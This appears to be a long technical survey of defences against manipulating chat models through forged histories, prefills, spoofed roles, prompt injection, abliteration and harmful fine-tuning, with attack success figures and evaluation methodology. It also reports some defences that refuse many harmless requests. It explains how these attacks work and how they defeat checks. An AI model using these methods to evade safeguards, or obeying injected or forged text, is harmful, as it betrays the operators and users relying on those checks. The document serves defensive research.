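Giovanny and colleagues explain these results with what they call a coverage theorem, which builds on their division of the pipeline into stored history, fetched content and current instructions. A hash check catches every unauthorised change to the stored history and never flags a history that is unchanged. A provenance check compares the recorded source and role of each fetched document with a list of expected ones, and catches documents whose record is missing or forged. Neither check detects attacks outside its own part of the pipeline.

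The proof for stored history is that any change alters at least one byte, so a good hash function gives a different value. For fetched content, the theorem is worded to cover all content attacks, but the proof covers only those that leave a fault in the record. If someone breaks into the kettle maker's real website and changes the guarantee, the false page arrives with a good record. In the tests, which used visible faults, the provenance check caught all 60 forged source records and all 60 forged role markers, with no false alarms.

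The researchers argue informally that no check outside the model can catch every instruction override without also flagging legitimate instructions. A simple example supports this better than their abstract argument. "Ignore the old price list" is a legitimate instruction from the shop's manager but an attack from a reviewer. A filter that checks only the words has to treat both the same way. Checking the source as well lets it separate these two, but not an attacker and an honest customer who both write in the user's message box.

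The theorem applies only to attacks that work through a single change. One composite attack split a false claim into pieces that look harmless separately but support one another when the model reads them together. No check flagged any piece, and Gemini adopted the claim in 19.5% of turns with three pieces and 34.1% with ten. Another composite attack, built from forged reasoning, had no effect on either model tested.

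Much of the theorem follows from its definitions, because the paper sorts the attacks and the checks by the same parts of the pipeline. The theorem is still a useful guide to where each check belongs. The measurements come from one study by three independent researchers, who took the attacks and the undefended baselines from their own earlier work. They fixed their main claims and thresholds before the large runs and released the code, so other teams can repeat the tests.

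### Separating instructions from data

The operator decides which role each piece of text arrives in. The kitchen shop should put customers' reviews in a tool message and keep them out of the system prompt. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the developer guide to the check on reasoning blocks, similarly advises developers to send a file only as a tool result if users wouldn't expect Claude to trust it.

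The shop's server should also keep the template fixed. The browser sends only one string of text, and the server places it in a user turn, encodes any typed markers as ordinary characters, and chooses the reasoning and sampling settings. The server also closes every earlier assistant message before opening the new reply. These steps prevent a visitor from adding a system message, switching on a host's prefill option, or leaving an assistant turn unfinished for the model to continue.

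A stricter design puts instructions and data in separate channels and uses a model trained to follow only the instruction channel. Giovanny and colleagues cite a 2024 system of this kind that cut the success rate of one type of injection from 96% to 0%. In that type, the attacker fakes a finished answer and then adds a new task. How well the design works against other attacks depends on the model's training, which an operator renting a model can't change.

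The shop can avoid relying on the conversation for important actions. Before issuing a discount code, its software can check the order database to confirm that the customer qualifies. The assistant might still confirm a forged offer, but the software wouldn't issue a code.

### Guard models and limits on attempts

A guard model classifies text by its content, regardless of who wrote it, so it can still block a harmful answer after a forged history has got past the other checks. In Microsoft's blog post, Russinovich and Salem recommend filtering both input and output, alongside their other remedies.

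Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes classifiers of this kind around several recent Claude models. They can decline a request before the model writes anything or stop the reply partway through. The response usually includes the policy area, such as cyber or biological harm, and developers can have another Claude model try the request instead. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work can also trigger the classifiers. It tells developers to discard partial replies, but an attacker can keep any instructions he received before the reply stopped.

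A guard detects only the kind of content it is designed to detect. A classifier for dangerous content has no basis for flagging an offer of 40% off a kettle, so the shop would need a guard, or a plain rule, for unauthorised offers. Giovanny and colleagues tested a guard designed to detect overriding instructions. It acted on 103 of 220 turns that contained one, and on 4.5% of harmless turns that resembled one. Gemini still adopted the false claim in 12.6% of the turns where the guard acted, compared with 21.4% where it did not.

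Limits on attempts make every other defence more effective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack works 2% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% in ten attempts and 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98% in 200. A limit of ten attempts per account would hold an attacker with one account to the 18% chance, but an attacker with 20 accounts would still get 200 attempts.

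Anthropic reports that campaigns to copy its models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts. Some of its measures target people who switch accounts. For example, on several models a reasoning block works only in the account that produced it or a linked one, which makes it harder to keep using old transcripts after a ban.

Anthropic also makes repeated attempts slower and more expensive. Declined requests count against a customer's rate limits, and Anthropic charges for some of them even when the model has written nothing. The charged requests include those that the classifiers associate with biological harm or with extracting Claude's reasoning. Anthropic limits these charges to categories where it has measured few false alarms, so that honest customers seldom pay for a classifier's mistake.

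A shop's visitors all reach the host through the shop's single account, which makes it harder for the host to spot one persistent attacker. Anthropic lets the shop attach an anonymous identifier for each visitor to help detect abuse. The shop can also set its own limits, though a visitor who doesn't have to log in can get around many of them by starting a new session.

### Genuine histories that mislead

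A valid tag proves that a message is the one the server stored, but not that it is true. Giovanny and colleagues state this as a lemma. If the kettle assistant mistakenly tells a customer that the guarantee lasts five years, the server signs that message too. When the customer asks again, the model reads its earlier answer in a valid history and may well repeat the mistake.

People can also manipulate a model through genuine turns. A visitor might spend ten messages building a false story about a lost voucher, and each message would carry a correct tag. Russinovich and Salem observed that once a model had given out restricted information on one topic, it could become more likely to reveal related details. An attacker who gets one such answer by any method can then continue the conversation with genuine turns.

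Material from third parties has the same problem. Apps connected to ChatGPT could place misleading messages in a conversation even though OpenAI held the history on its own servers. A signature would have confirmed that those messages were unaltered, but it would not have made them safer to follow.

### The same defences around open weights

All of these defences can run outside the model, so an honest operator can use them with an open-weight model as easily as with a closed one. *Multi-Turn Conversations*, documentation from the German AI company Aleph Alpha, shows an open-weight Qwen3 model running with conversation history stored on the server. The client sends a new message and the identifier of the previous response, and the server follows the stored chain back to recover the earlier conversation. The kitchen shop could do the same with gpt-oss and add signed records, a guard model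 and limits on attempts.

Someone who runs the same weights on their own computer can leave out all of these defences. They don't need to forge a tag, because nothing there checks for one.

Russinovich and Salem accept that storing the history on the server or signing it mainly suits models behind an API. For open-weight models, they suggest changing the model so that it rejects any history with an invalid signature.

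The weight holder could remove such a check. If it is ordinary code that runs before the neural network, the holder can delete it or make it approve everything. If the developer somehow trains it into the weights, the holder can try to edit or fine-tune it away, or download a copy from someone who has already removed it, as people already do with refusals.

Even if the holder left the check in place, he could probably get the key k. A model that continues conversations offline has to sign each of its own replies, or they would fail the check at the next turn. HMAC uses the same key to make a tag and to check it, so k would have to be on his machine. He could read it and sign an invented discount offer.

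Public-key signatures avoid this problem by using a private key to sign and a public key to check. The developer could publish the public key with the weights and keep the private one. The holder then couldn't sign a forgery, but the model's genuine replies would also have to go to the developer's server for a signature, so the model would no longer work offline. Storing the private key in tamper-resistant hardware would let the model sign offline, but the holder could still remove the check and run the weights on another machine.

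The model's own outputs are a poor substitute for a signature. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* treats a geometric property of a model's output scores as a secret key. This key is hard to work out from the outputs alone, but someone with the weights isn't limited to the outputs. The method also verifies only that a certain model produced an output, so a reply to a forged history would pass, because the model did produce it.

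A check on earlier turns would also miss a false dialogue pasted into a single new message. In the tests described earlier, this method succeeded less often than using separate turns, but still worked in most cases.

Microsoft's suggestion could still help honest operators if developers built the check into the software for serving open-weight models and turned it on by default. A default check could have protected the shops whose chatbot plugins accepted any conversation history the browser sent.

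## Resistance trained into the model

A developer can also train a model to resist manipulation. This resistance is part of the weights, so it helps even a business that has installed no other defence, and it remains when someone downloads the model and runs it themselves. But training doesn't give the model a way to verify who wrote a message, and anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove the resistance.

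### Ranking instructions by role

An instruction hierarchy ranks the roles in a conversation, and a developer trains the model to follow the higher role when instructions conflict. OpenAI's hierarchy has four levels, which are system, developer, user and tool, in that order. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it as a procedure. The model starts with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and goes through the roles from the top. If the instructions in role i allow the replies in Cᵢ, then

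Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one reply remains

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

Suppose the kitchen shop's developer message limits the assistant to products and deliveries. If a visitor asks for an answer in French, the model gives one, because it can do so and still follow the developer message. If he asks the model to do his programming homework, it declines, because the request conflicts with that message.

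Taken literally, this rule would also make the model obey a customer's review that tells it to mention a rival's kettle, unless someone higher up had forbidden it. OpenAI's published rules avoid this by giving tool output no authority by default. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) treats every message as part instruction and part data, and notes that the split depends on context. The same email can be information in one conversation and an implied order to share confidential details in another.

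A model can score well on simple tests of the hierarchy by refusing anything suspicious, but this would make it useless to honest customers. Guo and colleagues tried to prevent this when they trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and a grader rewards the good ones. The tasks were easy, such as keeping a PIN secret or including a certain word, so a short program could grade them. A second model without safeguards wrote the conflicting messages and kept revising them against the model in training. Some tasks only looked forbidden, and the model received no reward for refusing those.

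The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 robustness tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's own set of prompt injections against agents, the score rose from 44% to 100%, but those attacks were fixed in advance. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models, offered a bounty for success, and let them revise their attacks as they went.

| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks where the attacker succeeded | Success per attempt |
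|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a monitor on the output | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The trained model was clearly harder to break, though people who kept trying still succeeded on about one task in nine. An attacker model trained against it also succeeded more and more often. The training lowered a score for how well users liked the replies in ordinary use from 0.46 to 0.40. The score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%.

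GPT-5-Mini is a closed model, but OpenAI released the training tasks, so developers of open-weight models can use them too. Other researchers have extended the method. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reason, before they answer, about whether a user's request conflicts with the system prompt. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a level for each user's settings, which makes five levels and ten pairs that can conflict. An operator can't add levels this way because developers fix the role labels during training (*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, 2026). The kitchen shop might want its own product descriptions to outrank customers' reviews, but if both arrive as tool output, the hierarchy ranks them equally.

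### When the label is false

An instruction hierarchy defines how much authority each role has, and it depends on the role labels being correct. If a chatbot plugin accepts a forged system message from the visitor's browser, a perfectly trained model should follow that message over anything in the user's turn. Better training could therefore make this attack more reliable. The operator has to authenticate the roles before the hierarchy is of any use.

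The ranking also does little to stop a forged assistant turn. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* ranks conversation history below the user and above tools, but the forged discount offer needs no authority. It makes a confirmation the natural next message, and the instruction to go ahead, "Yes, please", is a real user message in its proper role.

Even accurate role labels may not have the intended effect. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that models can internally give a user's request more weight than the system prompt that forbids it. Ye and colleagues, who found that models judge a text's role more by its writing style than by its tags, argue that models resist injections mainly by recognising familiar attacks. In one of their tests, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a private file. Five of the six models obeyed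 an ordinary injection at most 2% of the time, and the open-weight gpt-oss-20b did so 26% of the time. When the page also contained invented reasoning in the model's own style, the rates for the six models were 56–70%. They also found that text looks less like a system message to the model the later it appears in the context, and that putting system tags around it makes no difference.

Guo and colleagues report some contrary evidence. Their trained model also improved against types of attack absent from its training data, including fake system messages placed inside a lower-priority message. Ye and colleagues did not test that model, so it is unclear whether it tracks roles better or just recognises more attacks.

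A well-trained hierarchy makes an attack harder for a content author or an app user, provided the operator labels the text correctly. An API customer writes the developer message, so the hierarchy protects only the provider's rules from them. A weight holder can write in every role, including the highest.

### Why refusals are shallow

Prefills work well because refusal training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed this by comparing two chat models, from the Llama 2 and Gemma families, with the base models they were made from. They fed each pair the same harmful answers and measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each token. The difference was large at the start and small afterwards, so the chat model continued a harmful answer much as the base model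 would.

The researchers also ran the test in reverse, using the Llama 2 base model, which had no safety training. It gave harmful replies to 68.6% of their requests, but the rate fell to 2.1% when they started its replies with a short apology and refusal. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than to start its replies with a refusal.

This matches the earlier toy case of a prefill. Shallow training makes the model less likely to open its reply with compliance but hardly changes how it continues after such an opening, so an attacker who writes that opening still succeeds.

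Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example replies don't write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for the grader to penalise.

### Training on replies that begin badly

To repair this, Qi and colleagues supplied the missing examples. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. During training, they cut the harmful answer off after k tokens and taught the model to continue with the refusal. Half the time k was zero, which is ordinary refusal training, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. In the kettle shop example, the model would learn to follow "Your 40% discount code is" with "Sorry, I can't offer discounts". They also included harmless requests paired with the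 model's original answers, to preserve its other behaviour.

The table shows the effect on the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2, measured as the percentage of 330 harmful requests for which each attack succeeded.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| String optimised with gradients | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Most harmful reply across many sampling settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |

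The repair cost little in ordinary use. On a standard comparison of helpfulness, the model's win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Longer prefills get past this defence more often. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave a Gemma 2 model repaired in this way the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer. It refused 47–61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the unrepaired model refused at most 1.3% of the time. They counted only recognisable refusals within the next 50 tokens, so they may have missed some replies that became harmless in another way. Even so, a model trained to recover from prefills of up to 100 tokens probably can't be relied on to recover at 500. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

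Newer training may affect tokens later in the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models in stages and measures how strongly the models suppress each token of an unsafe answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression across three models was 2.7 times as strong as after standard training, and the models resisted prefills better.

This kind of training is most useful on a service that lets customers write the start of a reply, or behind a website that accidentally lets visitors do so. Someone who has the model's weights can write a longer opening, or bypass the training by editing the weights.

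### J-Anchor

Two proposals from November 2026 deal with prefills and abliteration separately. The first, *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026), tries to restore a model's refusal after a prefill has weakened it.

The researchers used the Jacobian lens, a method that translates a model's internal activations into the words they make more likely, to follow two signals, one associated with refusing and the other with recognising harm. Both signals weakened as the model read further into a prefilled answer. The refusal signal fell to the level of a harmless conversation, but the harm signal stayed above it.

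J-Anchor reads both signals just before the prefill begins, in units of standard deviations above the average for harmless requests. If their combined score is too low, it leaves the conversation alone. Otherwise it sets a target for refusal,

target = ρ × max(refusal signal, harm signal)

where ρ is 2 or 3, depending on the model. At each token of the prefill, it adds back whatever is missing. Suppose the refusal signal starts at 1.2, the harm signal is 2.0 and ρ is 3, so the target is 6. If the refusal signal falls to 0.5 during the prefill, J-Anchor adds 5.5. Once the model is writing for itself, J-Anchor steps in only when the signal drops below its starting value of 1.2. The real method does this in many layers and along several directions at once.

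The table gives attack success rates in per cent on StrongREJECT's 313 requests. The short prefill is a fixed text that promises instructions, and the long one is 500 tokens of a harmful answer.

| Model | Short, undefended | Short, J-Anchor | Long, undefended | Long, J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2 | 1.0 | 90.4 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 82.7 | 0.0 | 92.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3 | 0.3 | 91.7 | 0.0 |
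| Qwen3-8B | 67.7 | 3.8 | 90.7 | 11.5 |

J-Anchor increased the models' refusal rate on harmless requests by up to 5 percentage points according to the main judge and up to 9 according to a second one. The judges disagreed much more about a rival defence from Zhang and colleagues, which briefly inserts the marker for a new assistant turn partway through the reply and uses the model's reaction to detect harm. On Qwen3.5-4B, one judge found that this defence refused 41% of a set of safe requests, and the other found 5%. J-Anchor's rate was 6–7% with either judge, so which defence refuses fewer safe requests depends on which judge is right.

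J-Anchor's main weakness is the check that determines whether it steps in. In a harder test on Qwen3.5-4B, the attacker led up to the request over several turns and then added a long prefill. J-Anchor failed to switch on in 16 of 100 conversations, and 13 of those ended in a harmful answer, compared with one of the other 84. Removing the check isn't a good option, because doing so cut the same model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 87% to 43%.

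The tests also don't show whether J-Anchor would withstand stronger attacks. All four models are small, and the researchers turned off reasoning in the two Qwen models. The short prefill used the same wording throughout, although Struppek and colleagues found that success varies greatly between openings. Nobody designed a prefill specifically to defeat J-Anchor.

J-Anchor runs alongside the model without changing its weights, so anyone who holds the weights can choose not to run it. It best suits a host that serves an open-weight model and lets customers prefill replies. A shop that rents a closed model can't add it, because J-Anchor needs access to the activations. It probably wouldn't stop the kettle buyer either, because talk of a discount doesn't resemble the harmful requests that trigger it.

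### Noticing a prefill and resisting it

A model might also resist manipulation by detecting that it didn't write earlier text attributed to it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, using harmless preferences, such as indie games versus blockbusters, so that a model wouldn't reject the text just because it was dangerous. They kept only questions that a model answered consistently, then inserted text arguing for one of the options as part of the model's reasoning, the first 25 or so words of its answer, or a complete earlier turn.

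They counted the model as resisting if its final answer departed from the inserted preference. To measure detection, they asked the model afterwards whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9–35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on the type, and never attributed its own text to someone else.

Detection and resistance often did not occur together. When the researchers had written the start of the answer, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the imposed preference and then correctly disowned the text in 28% of trials, and resisted without detecting anything in 12%. Resistance without detection was more common than detection without resistance when earlier turns were forged (28% against 4%) and when reasoning was inserted (25% against 11%). Across all the models and conditions, detection accuracy and resistance were almost uncorrelated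 (0.08).

Detection and resistance also seem to depend on different cues. Rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made Claude models much more likely to detect it, but had little consistent effect on resistance. Resistance depended mostly on whether the text went against the model's usual preference. A model can therefore return to its usual answer without detecting the tampering.

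A test that measured only detection would overstate how well Claude Opus 4.5 withstands a prefilled answer, because a model that follows the text and disowns it later has still done what the attacker wanted. Safety researchers also use prefills to see how a model behaves after a bad start. A model that recognises the setup may behave better in their tests than in real use, and measuring only resistance would miss this.

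The detection figures also depend on how the researchers prompted the models. With the strongest prompting, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the inserted reasoning, but when models only had to continue a conversation, they almost never mentioned that a turn had been replaced. Some apparent detection came from formatting errors, such as hidden tags that the testing software had left in the messages. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most coding transcripts, whether or not it had written them.

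An operator can't rely on this ability as a defence against any of the four kinds of attacker. It is weakest when the attacker imitates the model well, and giving the models examples of their own writing to imitate made the inserted text harder to detect.

### INSEP

The other November proposal is aimed at weight holders. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, train a model so that abliteration has less to work with. To find the refusal direction, an attacker averages the model's activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and takes the difference. INSEP makes the two groups overlap along that direction. It measures how far apart they are with

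d = (mean for harmful − mean for harmless)² / (sum of the two variances)

Suppose the means are 6 and 2 and each variance is 1, so d = 16/2 = 8. If training moves the means to 4.2 and 4.0, d falls to 0.02, and the direction the attacker calculates contains very little information about refusal.

Training could reach that result by destroying the model's ability to refuse. INSEP therefore also rewards the model for keeping its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests, and for refusing after a compliant opening, as in Qi and colleagues' repair. At every step, it trains on the requests whose activations are still easiest to separate.

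The researchers tested INSEP and six earlier defences on eight open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion weights. The table shows average harm scores for one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (full compliance). Heretic is a free tool that automates abliteration.

| Attack | Undefended | INSEP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard abliteration | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Affine editing, a variant | 0.58 | 0.06 |
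| Removal of several directions | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Heretic | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Prefill | 0.10 | 0.02 |

With INSEP, the model's score on a general knowledge test did not change, and it refused only slightly more harmless requests. Some of the other defences looked safe only because they had damaged the model. With one of them, Llama-3.2-1B did almost no harm but refused 86% of harmless requests. The overall score therefore combines harm, quality of replies and knowledge. On this score, INSEP averaged 0.80 across the eight models, compared with 0.56 for the next best defence and 0.47 for no defence. It did worst on Mistral-7B, at 0.63.

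INSEP stores its defence in an adapter, a small set of added weights trained while the original weights stay fixed, and needs no extra step when the model runs. A developer would have to merge the adapter into the model before its first release, because an attacker could leave out a separate file or use an earlier, undefended version. The original versions of all eight test models are already public, so anyone who wants to abliterate one can start from the undefended copy.

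Most of the attackers in these tests estimated the refusal direction from requests that overlapped with INSEP's training data, although INSEP also held up against one who used separate requests. The researchers did not test an attacker who searches for a new direction in the defended model, and they acknowledge that refusal may not depend on a single direction. They also did not test fine-tuning on harmful examples, which an attacker who has the weights can try when abliteration fails.

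### Does the training survive fine-tuning?

There is little evidence on whether trained resistance survives fine-tuning, and most of it suggests that it does not. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six small updates to the weights. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens, so shallow refusals may be easy to remove for the same reason they are easy to bypass.

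Their repaired model resisted better than the original, but not well enough to stop a determined attacker. After full training on the harmful examples, it gave harmful replies to 55.2% of requests, compared with 88.9% for the original. When the researchers hid a trigger phrase in the training data, the repaired model gave harmful replies to 80.0% of requests with the trigger, compared with 90.9% for the original.

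Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident, and the repair worked much better against this. After training on a set of dialogue summaries, the original model gave harmful replies to 23.4% of requests and the repaired one to 2.1%. This would help a kitchen shop adapt an open-weight model to its own products without undoing the developer's safety training.

Qi and colleagues also designed a fine-tuning method that limits how much training can change the first five tokens of a response. Fine-tuning the original model this way on the harmful examples kept its rate to 4.6%. A host that sells fine-tuning could impose this method on its customers, but a weight holder chooses the training method and would use ordinary fine-tuning.

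Trained resistance can therefore protect other people's systems from app users and API customers, and it can make attacks more work for someone who holds the weights. None of these results shows that it can stop a weight holder who is willing to retrain the model.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

All of these methods leave the model's knowledge in place and try to control when the model uses it. A developer can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data. If a model never learned how to make a weapon, a forged turn or a prefill can't extract that information, though the model may still write something that sounds plausible.

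O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered text relevant to biological threats out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. Six steps undid Llama 2's refusals, but the comparison is loose because teaching a model a subject takes more training than removing its refusal to discuss one it already knows.

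The same study found the main weakness of filtering, which is that the models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the context, for instance from a search tool. Filtering limits what an attacker can extract from the weights, but it doesn't stop the model from using a document the attacker supplies.

An ordinary jailbreak test also can't easily show whether filtering training data has worked. OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss for harmful content, especially hazardous biology knowledge. With prefills, gpt-oss-120b still gave harmful-looking answers to every ClearHarm request, but nobody checked them for accuracy. The model may have learned more than OpenAI intended, or its answers may have been convincing nonsense.

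Filtering has to happen before the main training, so it can't fix a model that is already public. It may also remove material that honest biologists need. It helps only against harms that depend on specialised knowledge, and a model doesn't need such knowledge to write an abusive message or issue a discount that the kitchen shop never offered. Nor can filtering protect the shop's codes and customer records, because they reach the model through the context rather than its training data.

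## How evaluations should state the attacker's access

Two 2026 tests of gpt-oss-120b produced very different results, which can both be right because the attackers could do different things. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), in which the attacker could send one message, found that jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses by only 3.3 percentage points. Struppek and colleagues tested an attacker who ran the model and had 115 tries, and got harmful answers to at least 99% of their requests by prefilling the model's replies. The owner of the kitchen shop couldn't tell from the two figures alone which was closer to the risk from a visitor to the shop's website.

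### What "black-box" and "white-box" leave out

Researchers usually describe access as black-box or white-box. A black-box attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs. A white-box attacker can also read its weights and internal calculations. Neither term covers what the attacker can write, which is mostly what manipulating a conversation depends on.

The term "black-box access" doesn't specify whether an attacker can prefill, meaning write the start of the model's reply. Prefilling requires no knowledge of the weights, and some hosts offer it as a feature. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, the reference page for the company's hosted models, describes a setting that forces the reply to start with the customer's text. In thinking mode, the customer can supply reasoning text as well. Huawei Cloud also sells prefix completion. Customers of these services have black-box access, but so do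 customers of hosts that reject prefills.

Studies that use the same label can therefore assume very different attackers. Maple and colleagues assume an attacker who submits a single prompt in one stateless exchange and reads the response. This attacker can't write earlier turns or the system prompt, and can't revise the prompt after a refusal. This fairly describes someone who pastes a known jailbreak into a chat window. All eight models in the benchmark are open-weight, but the testers reached them through a hosting company, Together AI, and tried nothing that requires a downloaded copy.

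The black-box attacker that Xu and colleagues describe can do much more, including revising prompts after each response and rehearsing on a substitute model. Their white-box attacker can also optimise prompts with gradients. But they rule out prefilling and fine-tuning for both attackers, to study jailbreaks that arise from the model's own behaviour and not from external manipulation. This keeps the study focused, but it means the white-box attacker has the weights and doesn't use two of the easiest ways to exploit them. A defence that withstands this attacker may still fail against an ordinary attacker with the weights, who can use both.

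*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides access into three levels. The white-box attacker knows everything about the model. One black-box attacker sees the model's scores for possible tokens, and the other sees only the generated text. All three have plenty of computing power, because the researchers wanted to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort it takes. These levels are more precise than the usual split into white-box and black-box, but they are still based on what the attacker can see. The black-box attackers may send "arbitrary inputs", which leaves open whether an input can include a false assistant turn or the start of a reply.

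The label "black-box" can also hide differences in safeguards. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), outside evaluators with black-box access can sometimes query a version of the model that doesn't refuse, with its safety classifiers turned off. Ordinary customers can't do this. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* found that published attacks also assume different kinds of access, and some need to modify the target's system prompt. To compare them fairly, it limited every attack to writing a single user message.

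### How repeated attempts change the result

If each try at a forbidden request has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 10% for five tries, 64% for 50 and 90% for 115. Only the number of tries differs between these cases, so readers learn very little from a success rate reported without it.

The 90% also depends on every request having the same 2% chance of success on each try. Suppose instead that 2% of requests always succeed and the rest never do. A test would then give 2% whether it made one try per request or 115. If half the requests had a 4% chance per try and the other half had none, 115 tries would succeed on about 50% of them. A tester therefore can't calculate the success rate over many tries from the average success rate on one.

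In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that published comparisons often mix the two kinds of rate. One study of Llama 2 reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The study's attack had 392 tries at each request, across 49 sampling configurations, while the rival's rate was based on one reply per request. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

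They also sent unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, and some of the supposedly harmful requests were harmless, such as one for tips on adult dating apps, so neither rate is a good measure of danger. But the small gap between the rates suggests that much of the jailbreak's apparent success could have come from repetition.

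Attackers gain more from repeated tries when they can control sampling. In the same study, the average success rate of a single try stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but raising the temperature clearly increased the chance of at least one success in 49 tries. At higher temperatures, more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none, and repeated tries can turn a small chance into a large one. A single-try test therefore doesn't measure the advantage of being able to set the temperature and try again.

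A host can cap tries, charge for them or suspend an account, because every request passes through its server. Someone running the model on their own computer faces none of these limits, so the 115-try success rate is a reasonable estimate of what a patient local user could achieve. On a hosted service, an attacker's success rate depends on how many tries they can make before the host stops them. Outsiders rarely know that number, so testers can publish success rates for several numbers of tries.

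Evaluations can also estimate an attack's cost in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would spend to find a reusable jailbreak, based on the price of each query and how often attacks succeed. It also considers how much the working attacks differ. A model vulnerable to ten unrelated attacks is cheaper to break than one vulnerable to ten variations of the same attack. A dollar estimate is easier to interpret than a success rate, but it doesn't include the risk of losing an account. *Fair ASR* (2026) proposes a simpler way to compare attacks, by giving each one the same number of calls to the target model.

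The variety of an attacker's attempts matters as well as their number. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compared the best single version of an attack with all its tested versions together. Across two families of attacks and three models, using every version raised the share of requests on which the attack succeeded by 18 to 33 percentage points. A report should therefore state whether the attacker repeated one prompt or tried several.

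### Attackers who learn from their failures

An attacker who changes the attack after each failure can do much better than one who works through a fixed list. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks tuned to each one. In the original evaluations, attack success rates had been near zero for most of these defences. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

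Two of the defences mark trusted text or repeat the user's instructions after untrusted material. A standard set of fixed prompt injections succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search for better wording raised this to more than 95%. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. These results are for a determined attacker with a large budget, so they don't measure how often an ordinary visitor to the shop would succeed. They show that a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will hold once attackers adapt to it.

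The attacker's knowledge of the defence also affects the success rate. One of the 12 defences, MELON, runs the model a second time with a different task and checks whether the model takes the same actions, which would suggest that a hidden instruction caused them. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about this check and 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it, because the search then found instructions that took effect only in the first run.

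In tests of separate classifiers that detect injections, the attacker received the classifier's confidence score after each try. This score makes the search much easier because it shows whether a failed attempt came close. A visitor using a shop's chatbot would normally see only a refusal. The detectors might resist attacks for longer on such a service, although people in a red-teaming competition also defeated them with limited feedback. Together, the competition's more than 500 participants succeeded in every scenario the researchers examined, but one person working alone would probably do worse.

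### When the user can't see the reasoning

Whether an attack counts as a success can depend on which part of the reply the attacker sees. Struppek and colleagues counted a prefill as a success even if the harmful material appeared only in the reasoning trace and the model refused in its final answer. This criterion suits tests of a model run locally, but it would overstate the risk on a service that hides the trace.

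Suppose an attack on 100 requests produces 20 harmful final answers and another 60 replies in which only the reasoning is harmful. Someone with the model's weights can read both the reasoning and the answer, and so gets harmful material for 80 requests, while a customer who sees only the answer gets it for 20. If the tester publishes only the 80%, the host can't work out how often its customers can get harmful material. If the tester scores only final answers, the result understates what someone with the weights can obtain.

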